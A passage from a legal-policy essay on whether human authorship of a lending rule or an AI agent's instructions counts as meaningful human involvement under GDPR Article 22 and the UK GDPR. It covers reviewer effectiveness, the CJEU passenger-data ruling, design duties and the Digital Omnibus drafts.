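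With a learned model, somebody chose what the model should predict and how much risk to accept. These choices are important, and one of them may decide a borderline case, but nobody chose to refuse people with this applicant's combination of income, address history and card use. The lender can therefore no longer say that somebody decided the applicant's outcome. If the model also retrains itself every night, even the person who approved it last month cannot vouch for today's version. The French Constitutional Council would not accept such a model unless the controller validated it again.

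An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that receives a task in ordinary language and chooses its own steps to complete it. The lender might write: "Refuse applicants who cannot afford the loan, and ask for more documents if anything is unclear." This policy settles very little, although a person again wrote every word of it and so seems to control the decisions. She has not said what "afford" means, which documents matter or how to compare a low income with a spotless record.

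Bovens and Zouridis distinguish laws with an if-then structure, which translate easily into software, from laws that only list the interests an official must weigh. The agent's instruction is of the second kind, and the agent does the weighing. The discretion that moved from the Dutch officials to the system designers has now moved to the agent, so no person holds it. If a manager told human loan officers to refuse anyone who could not afford the loan, nobody would say that the manager had decided each application, and the same is true when the instruction goes to a machine.

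The agent may well treat the applicant on 1,480 euros better than the fixed rule does. It could ask why his income fell, learn that he is about to return from parental leave and approve the loan. It has the advantage that it can consider facts the rule's author never thought of. But no person would have considered those facts, and the tests in both Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 22A of the UK GDPR depend on what people do.

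The UK's ICO (2026) told ministers on 29 May that it would produce guidance on agentic AI in 2026/27, alongside its code of practice on AI. Until then, its draft position that designing or building a system is not meaningful involvement seems to cover writing an agent's instructions too. For the EU institutions, the EDPS has warned in general terms against assuming that automated systems will operate under the conditions their designers expected, particularly in unpredictable settings. It adds that such systems often cannot assess the limits of their own capabilities. Someone who writes instructions for an agent that chooses its own steps has even less reason to assume it will operate under the expected conditions.

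Stricter instructions help only up to a point. The lender could tell the agent to refuse anyone with an income below 1,500 euros, or let the agent read the payslips and leave the refusal to the old software. Either way, the agent has to work out the applicant's income. It may count regular overtime for one applicant and leave it out for another with almost the same payslips, so equal cases may no longer get equal answers. If the agent arrives at 1,480 euros but another fair reading of the payslips gives 1,520, the refusal depends on a choice that nobody at the lender made.

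## Whether a case reviewer adds anything that the rule-writer did not

Regulators in the EU and the UK give weight to a reviewer who considers the applicant's file, but not to the person who wrote the rule. They assume that the reviewer will notice something the rule-writer could not have known and will act on it sensibly. If reviewers mostly notice nothing, or make results worse, the review that controllers must provide is a formality, and a lender could fairly ask why a carefully considered rule should count for less.

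### What a general rule cannot supply

The philosophical case for the reviewer rests on what Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, calls individual justice: a decision-maker should assess people on their own qualities and circumstances, without relying on generalisations about a group they belong to. Binns traces this idea to Aristotle's remark that some matters of human behaviour cannot be judged correctly in general terms. German lawyers call individual justice *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case.

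A rule cannot assess each applicant individually, however detailed it is. Once somebody has chosen which facts count, everyone who matches on those facts gets the same result. The lender's rule refuses an applicant with an income of 1,480 euros who is about to return from parental leave, and it also refuses one with the same income whose employer is about to close. The lender can add rent, savings and type of contract, but this only sorts applicants into smaller groups, and the software still treats everyone in a group the same way. Binns made this point about machine-learning methods intended to be fair to individuals by giving similar people similar results. It applies equally to rules that people write.

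A decision-maker who judges someone individually in this sense must be free to use information and reasons that nobody listed beforehand. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022), Binns concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. Part of the argument is weaker now that AI agents can work without a fixed list of facts, but the lender's software can use only two facts.

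In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) start from the premise that every rule has exceptions, by which they mean people it does not suit. A rule-writer who could identify those people in advance would correct the rule for them, so the exceptions that remain are the ones she did not foresee. This is a good answer to the claim that the lender's policy author has already considered every applicant. She may have carefully written a clause for parental leave, but the applicants her rule treats badly are the ones she did not think of.

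Cen and Raghavan were writing about rules derived from data, and some of the causes they list, such as unrepresentative training data, do not affect a hand-written rule in the same way. But hand-written rules are also subject to what they call partial observability, which means that a rule cannot tell two kinds of people apart if the fact that distinguishes them is not among its inputs. In their example, a computer science department admits graduate students based only on their undergraduate subject and grades, so it rejects qualified people who studied something else and then gained relevant work experience.

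In one of the legal examples, *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must first consider the individual offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence. The legislators' deliberation over the rule did not meet that requirement.

A refused loan is a much smaller matter, and Cen and Raghavan argue that the care a decision-maker owes depends on the risk of harm. When the risk is low, a cursory look may be enough. They also consider it impossible to evaluate every automated decision. Part of the care they ask for is examining the rule itself, including how far it accounts for individual differences and how uncertain its results are. Their argument therefore supports human involvement in individual cases when the stakes are high, but leaves much to the design of the rule when they are not.

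### A comma, a blank address and a dentist's appointment

The AP's 2025 consultation draft gives everyday examples of what a reviewer can catch. An algorithm may treat an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma. It may also lead to a wrong conclusion about a person whose address field is empty because the address is protected. In the warehouse example, it flags an employee who clocked in late because of a dentist's appointment.

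Both examples largely show the need for a better rule-writer. If a Dutch claimant means to enter 1250,00 euros and types 12500,0, a person would recognise the slip at once, but the system could also ask claimants to confirm any amount far above the usual range. Designers could likewise deal with the blank address by adding a box for protected addresses. But somebody probably had to come across a protected address before anyone thought of adding the box, and the person whose file it was needed a reviewer.

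The dentist's appointment is much harder to provide for in the rules. The employer could connect its clocking-in system to a register of medical appointments, but it would then hold sensitive information about the whole workforce to excuse a few late arrivals. The register also would not help the next employee, who might be late because of a burst pipe. A reviewer can ask each employee why they were late.

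The AP notes that even asking for more information can burden the person asked, and that the GDPR's limits on collecting data also apply to assessors. But a reviewer needs the extra fact only about the employee whose case is under review, whereas a rule that used it would require collecting it about everyone.

### Bias and inconsistency

A reviewer who can consider any fact may rely on one that should not count. Dutch officials, for example, considered a girl's case individually and gave her a smaller student grant because she could sew. The AP accepts that assessors may be biased and that removing their biases can be a reason to use an algorithm instead. It adds that people may struggle to weigh all the relevant factors at once and cannot always explain their conclusions, which are sometimes based only on a feeling.

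Inconsistency is itself an injustice. Aristotle also held that like cases should be treated alike, and a rule achieves this better than a team of reviewers. If one reviewer approves an applicant because of parental leave and a colleague refuses another applicant in the same position, the second applicant has a complaint she would not have had under a fixed rule. Binns treats this as a real difficulty and asks how individual justice can coexist with consistency and non-discrimination.

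He also warns that people may receive unequal amounts of human judgement. The British hiring managers, for example, read the applications of high scorers and skipped the rest, even though the lower scorers most needed somebody to look beyond the score.

Reviewers also generalise, as Cen and Raghavan acknowledge. Someone who approves the applicant on parental leave is probably applying an unwritten rule that people who return to full pay usually repay their loans. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that a human reviewer treats the applicant as unique. The practical difference is that the reviewer can choose the generalisation after learning the facts of the case, whereas the rule's author had to choose it before.

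Human mistakes also vary more than an algorithm's. Cen and Raghavan point out that if many employers use the same hiring algorithm, every one of them may reject a candidate it underrates. Human recruiters make different mistakes from one another, so a candidate who does not appeal to one employer may appeal to another.

### Airline passengers

*Ligue des droits humains* (CJEU, 2022, case C-817/19) concerned a system in which people had to control the criteria and also check the results. An EU directive requires the processing of booking data on everyone who flies into or out of the Union. In each member state, a passenger information unit compares the data with databases of wanted persons and objects and with criteria set in advance. The software flags passengers whom the authorities should examine further. A Belgian human rights association had challenged the national law implementing the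 directive.

The Court upheld the directive on a restrictive reading. The CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), explains that the units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. The criteria must single out people whom the authorities might reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime, and must take into account both incriminating and exonerating evidence. These requirements demand substantial human involvement at the design stage, but the Court did not consider that enough. Because the automated processing had produced a "fairly substantial number" of false positives in 2018 and 2019, the Court held that the system's suitability for its purpose "essentially depends" on the later non-automated check.

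An official must therefore examine each match individually to verify whether it concerns someone who may be involved in such crimes and whether the automated processing was discriminatory. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the result of this human review takes precedence over the automated result, and the Court wanted reliable documentation of the reviews.

The Court also addressed inconsistency among reviewers by requiring member states to give officials clear rules and objective criteria for the review, so that practice within each unit is uniform. Reviewers examine the individual passenger under written standards that another official or a court can check, so they lack the open-ended freedom that individual justice seems to call for. The analysis *A Directive altered beyond recognition* adds that the passengers concerned must be able to decide, with full knowledge of the relevant facts,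 whether to go to court.

The judgment is not a ruling on Article 22. According to its operative part, given in *CJEU Case C-817/19*, a page of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, the GDPR does not apply to the processing that the units carry out under the directive alone. The directive already provided for the individual review, and wrongful suspicion of terrorism is far more serious than a refused loan. A lender in Dublin could distinguish the case on each of these grounds, and a court in Belfast does not have to follow it. But the judgment contradicts the general claim that control of the criteria is all the human control that matters. The Court required both human control of the criteria and individual review, and it gave the errors that remained after the automated step as a reason for the review.

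### How reviewers perform

The Court said that the system depends on the *proper functioning* of the review, and there is considerable evidence that reviews often do not function properly. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. The policies are based on the assumption that people can do this effectively, and Green concluded from the available research that people generally cannot. An overseer may do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and by letting the agency that uses it avoid responsibility. Green saw limits to what better training and better-designed tools could achieve.

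Reviewers can fail by trusting the software too much. The AP gives the example of an assessor who interviews a job applicant and concludes that the applicant lacks leadership qualities. An algorithm has already given the applicant a 9 based on the cover letter. The assessor finds it hard to weigh an interview impression against a precise number, and starts to doubt the impression.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals of the kind the lender would employ. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. They added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they received money from a lender and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted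 who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out the last two.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those who had advice which kind of model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

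The professionals followed the generic models' advice as readily as the fair models'. Without AI, they had favoured women over men. With a fair model this preference disappeared, but with a generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The designers' decision to leave out two inputs therefore prevented gender bias, which the professionals' supervision of the generic models did not. The fair models did not remove bias over nationality. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

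The professionals did not simply obey the models either. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Those with AI advice earned no more than those without it, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. (The researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants, so this comparison may flatter the AI.)

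These results count against the idea that adding a human to a process automatically makes it fairer or more accurate. They are much weaker evidence against individual justice. The professionals saw the same six facts that the generic models used, and they chose between two people instead of reviewing a refusal. They could not speak to the applicants, so they could not have learned about circumstances such as a dentist's appointment. Participants interviewed afterwards believed they were better than the AI at judging an applicant's specific situation, but the experiment gave them no opportunity to show it.

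The interviews also showed that participants put their company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. More information would not solve this problem. The AP describes an extreme version, in which an insurance intermediary tells both the algorithm's designers and the assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. An assessor who follows this instruction adds very little to an algorithm designed around it.

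Judges seem to be less influenced by automated advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on AI tools that advise courts on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and found that the tools had a modest effect or none on those decisions. This suggests that judges do not just adopt the advice, but it does not establish that they are right to depart from it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for more research on the tools' accuracy and on how judges respond to them.

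Testimony from lending is more favourable to case reviewers. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes how banks' front-desk staff, risk analysts and outside agencies work with automated models. HIIG considers human judgement indispensable because real situations are often too complex for a purely algorithmic assessment. That fits what the Joint Research Centre's participants believed about their own work, though a bank would still need to find out how often its staff are right.

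### A thousand refusals

Reviewers can correct many mistakes and still leave more errors than they found. Suppose the lender's rule refuses 1,000 applicants in a month, 80 of whom would have repaid. Reviewers find and correct half of these 80 wrong refusals, but they also overturn some of the 920 correct ones, perhaps because an applicant has written a persuasive letter. If they overturn more than 40 correct refusals, the total number of errors rises above the original 80.

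| | Wrong refusals that remain | Correct refusals that reviewers overturn | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Reviewers overturn 5% of correct refusals | 40 | 46 | 86 |
| Reviewers overturn 2% of correct refusals | 40 | about 18 | about 58 |

If 920 refusals are correct and 80 are wrong, reviewers who overturn half of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones increase the total number of errors from 80 to 86. They are ten times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a correct one, but they fix 40 errors and introduce 46 because there are so many more correct refusals. Reviewers reduce the total only if they are more than 11.5 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a correct one (920 divided by 80). If they overturn half of the wrong refusals, the total falls only if they overturn less than about 4.3% of the correct ones.

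A better rule is harder for reviewers to improve on. Suppose the policy author improves the rule until only 20 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and the lender keeps its more careful reviewers. They correct 10 of the 20 wrong refusals but also overturn 2% of the 980 correct ones, which is almost 20, so errors rise from 20 to about 30. The reviewers work as well as they did under the old rule, when they reduced errors. On accuracy alone, a lender with a very good rule may therefore have a respectable argument against reviewing every refusal.

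The total counts every error as equally bad, which the people affected might dispute. Even the less careful reviewers cut the number of wrongly refused applicants from 80 to 40. But they also approved 46 loans to people who will not repay, which harms both the lender and the borrowers, who take on debts they cannot afford. If a wrongful refusal counts as twice as bad as a wrongful loan, the harm falls from 160 units to 126, so the review is worthwhile. Somebody has to choose that weighting, and it would probably be different for a state benefit.

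The lender would also find it difficult to fill in this table from its own records, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. It will eventually discover which of the overturned refusals had been correct, but not how many of the applicants it still refused would have repaid. It could lend to a small random sample of them, or ask a second reviewer to assess some files without seeing the first result. The second method is cheaper but measures only whether the reviewers agree. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained of a similar lack of feedback, which left them unable to judge how well they or the AI had done.

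### Being heard

If the lender replaced its reviewers with a second program that had the same error rates, every number in the table would stay the same. But no person would consider any applicant's case, and an applicant who wanted to explain a drop in income would have nobody to explain it to.

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to express their point of view whether or not the decision was wrong, so it protects their interest in being heard separately from accuracy. Cen and Raghavan connect this kind of consideration with dignity, meaning respect for each person's particular situation. Such respect does not require a decision in the person's favour. An applicant whom the lender rightly refused may still value being heard before the refusal is confirmed.

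Researchers ran into this difference while preparing *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage' (2018)*, a study of how people judge the justice of algorithmic decisions. They had planned to adapt standard questions from research on human decision-makers, including whether people had been able to express their "views and feelings" during the procedure. This kind of question proved difficult to interpret in preliminary tests, so they left it out. They attributed the difficulty partly to the hypothetical scenarios and partly to the question being too specific to dealings between humans.

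A reviewer who reads the file and confirms the refusal without hearing from the applicant may still be meaningfully involved. In that case, the applicant in Dublin loses the right under Article 22(3) that he might have had if the software alone had refused him. A review can therefore give an applicant less opportunity to speak than full automation would. The lender can prevent this by inviting applicants to comment before the reviewer decides, which also gives the reviewer facts that the rule does not use.

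### Whether poor review makes design count

The evidence against reviewers helps the lender in one respect, because it shows that a controller should not neglect its rule in the hope that somebody will catch the mistakes later. The results on gender in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also suggest that good design can prevent harm that reviewers would let through. But it does not follow that design should count as human involvement in a decision. When a review is only a token one, neither the reviewer nor the policy author has considered the applicant.

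Counting rule design as human involvement would also remove the safeguards from decisions that no one reviews, on the ground that reviewers of other decisions do their work badly. Green is very sceptical of reviewers, but instead proposed that a public agency should have to justify its use of an algorithm before adopting it, and produce evidence that the human oversight it plans will work. The public should then be able to examine and approve that justification. This would make the design stage more demanding without treating it as a substitute for considering individual cases.

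Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, notes that the GDPR makes controllers responsible for meaningful human intervention but sets no quality requirements for the people who provide it, and that the people affected have no influence over that quality. To improve reviewers, she proposes that controllers set standards for their skills and performance, and assess them as well as the software in the data protection impact assessments that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. She also proposes that controllers tell people how humans and software share the work, whether or not the decision counts as solely automated.

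For the lender, improving the reviews and improving the rule would largely be the same project. Suppose its reviewers record a reason every time they overturn a refusal, and 30 of the reasons in one year concern parental leave. The policy author can then write an exception for parental leave, which also protects applicants whose reviewer would have overlooked its relevance. This gives reviewers more time for circumstances that nobody has foreseen. The lender could also use the records to identify a reviewer who makes exceptions mainly for applicants of one nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring and clear guidance on when to override the system.

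Reviewers who see only an income and a number of missed payments can do little except repeat the rule or guess. They need the payslips, the applicant's explanation and enough time to read both. A lender unwilling to pay for that would do better to accept that its refusals are solely automated and give applicants the safeguards the law requires for such decisions.

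## Where rule design does count in law: exceptions, safeguards and design duties

Once the lender accepts that its refusals are solely automated, what its staff wrote into the rule affects whether the lender may legally automate them, what it must check before launch and how much it must explain to the applicant. Under EU law, the lender first needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2), however good the rule is.

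### Contract and consent

The contract exception covers a decision that is necessary for entering into, or performing, a contract with the person. A lender's need to decide whom to lend to does not show that it needs to automate the decision. In its guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party wanted the controller to show that no less intrusive method would be effective. It accepted that an employer with an exceptionally high number of job applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. A lender with 40 applications a week could hardly make that argument, but one with 40,000 could. A promise to answer within seconds would not help it much, because the lender chose to make the promise.

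Rule design matters to this test because some automated methods intrude more than others. The lender's rule uses two facts, while a competitor might also buy data on people's addresses and shopping habits. If the two methods predict repayment about equally well, the competitor will find it hard to argue that its method is necessary.

Explicit consent is a less practical route for a lender. Consent must be freely given, and an applicant who must accept automation or go without the loan has little choice. The lender would probably have to offer a human decision to anyone who declined, so it would still need human reviewers.

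Under either exception, the safeguards in Article 22(3) apply. The law then requires a complaints handler with the power to change the result, even though having one does not make the refusal a human decision.

Whichever exception the controller uses, Article 22(4) bars decisions based on special categories of data, such as health or trade union membership, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it. Both cases also require suitable safeguards. Income and missed payments are not special category data, but a payslip may show sick pay or union dues. A rule that takes a single figure from the payslip can avoid using such data more easily than an AI agent that reads the whole document.

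### Where the law has already fixed the answer

Several countries have used Article 22(2)(b), the exception for decisions that a law authorises, to permit full automation of bound decisions.

Article 40 of the UAVG, the Dutch act that implements the GDPR, lifts the prohibition for decisions needed to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task, as long as they are not based on profiling. According to October 2024 advice from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the legislature reasoned that a human adds nothing where the law leaves little or no room for judgement. The legislature's examples were awarding child benefit and adjusting a student grant after a parent's income changes.

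This resembles the lender's claim that a reviewer would have nothing left to consider. But the Dutch legislature drew a different conclusion from it. It treated child benefit decisions as solely automated and permitted them, rather than saying that they have human involvement because people wrote the rules.

Article 22(2)(b) also requires the authorising law to lay down suitable safeguards. The second paragraph of Article 40 only requires the controller to take suitable measures. According to the AP, this paragraph has no force under EU law because it leaves the safeguards to the body they should bind. On this view, a Dutch authority may automate a decision only if other legislation protects the citizen. This is a regulator's opinion, not a court judgment, but it follows closely from the wording of Article 22(2)(b).

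The other legislation is usually the Awb, the general act on Dutch administrative law. The AP considers it sufficient in many cases, though only if the automated process really carries out its requirements. Its explanation reads almost like a specification for the people who design the rules:

- The Awb gives citizens the chance to comment before certain unfavourable decisions. An authority cannot fully automate these, because the system cannot know whether somebody will comment or what they will say.
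- Decisions that only fix a payment or an entitlement are exempt from that step if a later objection can completely undo the harm. The system therefore has to recognise cases where it could not, such as a surprisingly large bill, due soon, for someone with a low income, and pass them to a person.
- An authority must take account of relevant information it already holds, including information in the citizen's favour. If the software cannot use it, a person has to handle the case.
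- The system should look for mistakes that citizens make to their own disadvantage, not just for those that cost the state money.

Officials who follow this list design the rule itself to take the individual into account. A rule can only do this up to a point, and under three of the list's four points the software can end up handing the case to a person or asking the citizen a question. For especially vulnerable groups, the AP would go further and might require that people can speak to a case handler before the decision.

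German law sets similar limits. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG), in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether a vague statutory term fits the facts. Tax and social security law have their own provisions, which allow full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case.

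Under a less well-known safeguard in section 24 of the same Act, an authority that uses automatic means must consider facts a person puts forward if they matter to the individual case and the automatic procedure would not have found them. Even a bound decision, where the law fixes what follows from the facts, can therefore need someone's attention, because the software may not have all the facts.

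Finland comes closest to treating rule design as what makes automation acceptable. Under amendments to its Administrative Procedure Act that took effect in May 2023, an authority may decide a matter automatically if it has assessed in advance that nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the points that do. The software must follow processing rules that a natural person drew up beforehand, which excludes models that derive their own rules from data. Related provisions on information management require the authority to document the process and make a formal decision before using it, so that particular officials are accountable for it.

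Finnish law thus makes human authorship of the rules a condition for automated decisions, but meeting that condition does not turn them into human decisions. The person concerned must normally be able to have the decision reconsidered free of charge, and the authority may not automate that reconsideration.

### Why the lender's limit is not a bound decision

The lender's software has no discretion to approve anyone below 1,500 euros, but only because of the lender's own policy, which the lender could change tomorrow. By contrast, the authority cannot alter an entitled family's claim to child benefit by rewriting its rule.

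The same difference arises inside public authorities. Suppose a statute says that an agency "may" waive a fee, and the agency adopts an internal guideline to waive it for anyone with an income below 1,200 euros. The guideline makes the software's task mechanical, but the agency still has discretion under the statute, and under German administrative law it is expected to depart from its guidelines in unusual cases. If the guideline could remove that discretion, section 35a would exclude almost no decisions from full automation.

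National exceptions can also cover private companies, but the German example is narrow. Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act lets an insurer automate a decision under an insurance contract if the decision grants the customer's request or applies binding fee schedules for medical treatment. If the insurer refuses any part of a claim under those schedules, it must offer human intervention. Unlike the lender's income limit, the fee schedules are imposed from outside the company.

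### Duties at the design stage

Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design and by default, expressly applies before a system handles its first case. The controller must take suitable measures both when it decides how to process the data and during the processing. These measures must put the GDPR's principles into practice, including fairness, accuracy and using no more data than necessary.

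For the lender, this duty covers the small choices its programmer made alone, such as what counts as income or as a missed payment. If a clerk types 1,200 instead of 2,100, a simple comparison with the figure the applicant entered online would reveal the mistake. Article 25 does not require that particular check, but a lender that knew its clerks mistyped incomes and built nothing to catch the errors would have trouble showing that it had designed for accuracy.

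Article 25 currently binds controllers but not the firms that sell them software, so a lender that buys its system is responsible for design choices someone else made. A draft that the Council of the EU discussed in May 2026, as part of the Digital Omnibus, would extend the article to processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. The article would then cover a firm that runs the system for the lender, but not necessarily one that only sells a licence.

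Article 35 requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. It always requires one for a systematic and extensive evaluation of personal aspects that is based on automated processing and leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This provision omits the word "solely", which appears in Article 22, so a lender that takes its refusals out of Article 22 by hiring reviewers must still assess the rule the reviewers rely on.

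The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The lender would have to ask how many of the people below its limit would have repaid, and whether the limit affects part-time workers or people on parental leave especially badly. The AP thinks that automated decisions almost always require an assessment, and that it should cover compliance with Article 22, including the adequacy of the safeguards. Each national authority now publishes its own list of processing that requires an assessment. The Council of the EU's position, agreed in October 2026, would replace these lists with a single European one.

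### Explaining the rule to the person it refused

Having human-written rules helps a controller most when it has to explain a decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract of about 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated her not creditworthy enough.

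The Court held that the controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

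A few months earlier, the AP had drawn a similar standard from the Advocate General's opinion in the case. Under that standard, a person should be able to check that the information is correct and that there is a verifiable causal link between the criteria and the result. The AP added that a public authority must state which rules it used for a decision, why they are relevant, and how it developed and validated them.

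The lender can meet this standard with a short explanation. It refused the applicant because his monthly income, counted after tax and without overtime, was 1,480 euros, and the minimum is 1,500. With 20 euros more and the same payment record, he would have got the loan. If the lender used a learned model, it would have to work out which changes in the data would have altered the score, and the answer might involve several changes at once.

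The words "actually applied" mean that if the written policy counts income before tax but the programmer used income after tax, the lender has to explain what the code did. A signed policy document is no defence in that case, and may even be used to prove the mistake.

### A system that people can oversee, and people to oversee it

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* of 2024 divides oversight duties between those who build a system and those who use it. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary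 competence, training and authority, and to support them.

A provider can comply with Article 14 by supplying a clear screen, an override button and good instructions. If the lender then assigns nobody to use the screen, the provider's design does not fulfil the lender's own duty. Under the Act, neither the provider's design nor the lender's staffing can replace the other.

Even when both are in place, a particular refusal may involve no human. Articles 14 and 26 require oversight of the system in use, which people can often provide by monitoring results and intervening when something looks wrong. For systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, Article 14(5) expressly adds a check on individual results, generally requiring two people to verify a match separately before anybody acts on it. The Act contains no such rule for credit scoring.

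The Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but the lender's fixed rule is probably not an AI system. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This is the clearest case in EU law of human authorship taking a system outside a law's scope. The boundary is not entirely sharp, because the Act covers some systems that draw inferences from knowledge people have encoded, but a rule that compares two figures with two limits is unlikely to be one of them.

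The AI Act's exclusion of human-written rules does not help the lender with Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act regulates a type of technology, so the origin of a system's rules is relevant. The GDPR applies to automated processing of personal data whether or not it counts as AI. If anything, the contrast weakens the lender's case, since the EU legislature evidently knew how to exclude human-written rules and did not do so in the GDPR.

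If the lender switched to a learned credit score, the AI Act's oversight duties would apply later than the EU first planned. McGinley (2026) reports in *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* that the rules for standalone high-risk systems, including those for essential services, will apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products under EU safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the EU adopted this part of its reform package on 29 June 2026.

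### What the UK still requires

By default, UK law now lets a controller automate an ordinary significant decision. The controller no longer needs contract, consent or a specific law to do so. It needs only a lawful basis, as for any processing of personal data, and must provide safeguards.

Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which defines the terms, sets the test of "no meaningful human involvement" and requires anyone applying it to consider how far the decision was reached by means of profiling. The rule's use of profiling is therefore relevant to whether there was human involvement, but this is unlikely to help the lender. The whole refusal comes from profiling, which suggests there was less room for a person to contribute.

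Article 22B keeps two restrictions. A controller may not use special categories of data to take a significant decision solely by automated means, unless the person has explicitly consented or the decision meets a stricter test involving a substantial public interest. A controller also may not take any significant decision solely by automated means if it relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis that removes the usual balancing of interests for purposes such as preventing crime. A lender that automatically refuses applicants because of a fraud flag will therefore need a different basis, even though preventing fraud is a recognised purpose.

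Article 22C requires four safeguards for every significant decision made without meaningful human involvement. The controller must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply to more decisions than the EU list, which the GDPR prescribes only for decisions based on contract or consent. A British benefits agency that automates decisions under a statute must provide all four, while an EU agency doing the same must provide whatever suitable measures its national law lays down.

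Article 22C requires the four safeguards only where a decision lacks meaningful human involvement. If ministers used their power under Article 22D to say that rule design counts as such involvement, the lender in Belfast would not have to provide any of them. The UK has already dropped the general prohibition, so avoiding the safeguards is nearly all that a UK controller can still gain by arguing that rule design counts.

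### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may also make automation easier to justify, though in a different way. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which a controller may take solely automated decisions. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating document dated 20 February, keeps the Commission's wording, under which a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where contract, law or explicit consent supports it.

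EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's proposed wording moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The tone did change, but the Commission kept the same three exceptions and the word "only". The change to the contract exception is more important. It would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means", so a lender would no longer have to explain why a person could not make the decision.

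The proposed recital added that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive one. To test necessity, a regulator would then compare one automated design with another instead of comparing automation with human review. The result would depend mostly on design choices such as whether to use a rule with two facts or a model with 200.

The Council presidency, which leads the talks between member states, removed the change in its February draft, so the current Article 22 would have stayed as it is. The draft still prints the deleted words, which makes it easy to misread, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* confirms that both the new Article 22 and its recital were removed.

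The change returned in another form in the draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 21 May. That draft restores the "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision and moves the exceptions into the first paragraph. It also keeps a recital under which the fact that a human could make the decision does not prevent the controller from automating it. In that draft, at least, member states accepted the Commission's main point but returned to the older, more protective phrasing.

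SCL's summary of the position the Council agreed on 21 October 2026 covers personal data, research, AI, cookies and incident reporting, but does not mention Article 22. A summary of the main changes can easily omit a smaller one, so the Council may still have changed the article. A lender would be unwise to plan on either version of the article, because the Council's position is only a starting point for negotiations with the European Parliament.

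Parliament has not yet adopted its own position. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The privacy organisation noyb has since analysed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy for its *Ranking* (2026) of the members of parliament. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament's position in February.

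Neither the Commission's wording nor the February and May drafts settle whether rule design counts as human involvement, but they affect a lender's incentive to argue that it does. If the contract exception no longer requires a Dublin lender to show that people could not make the decisions, the lender can admit that its refusals are solely automated and still automate them. It would then have much less reason to claim that its policy author took part in each one.

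### One refusal under two laws

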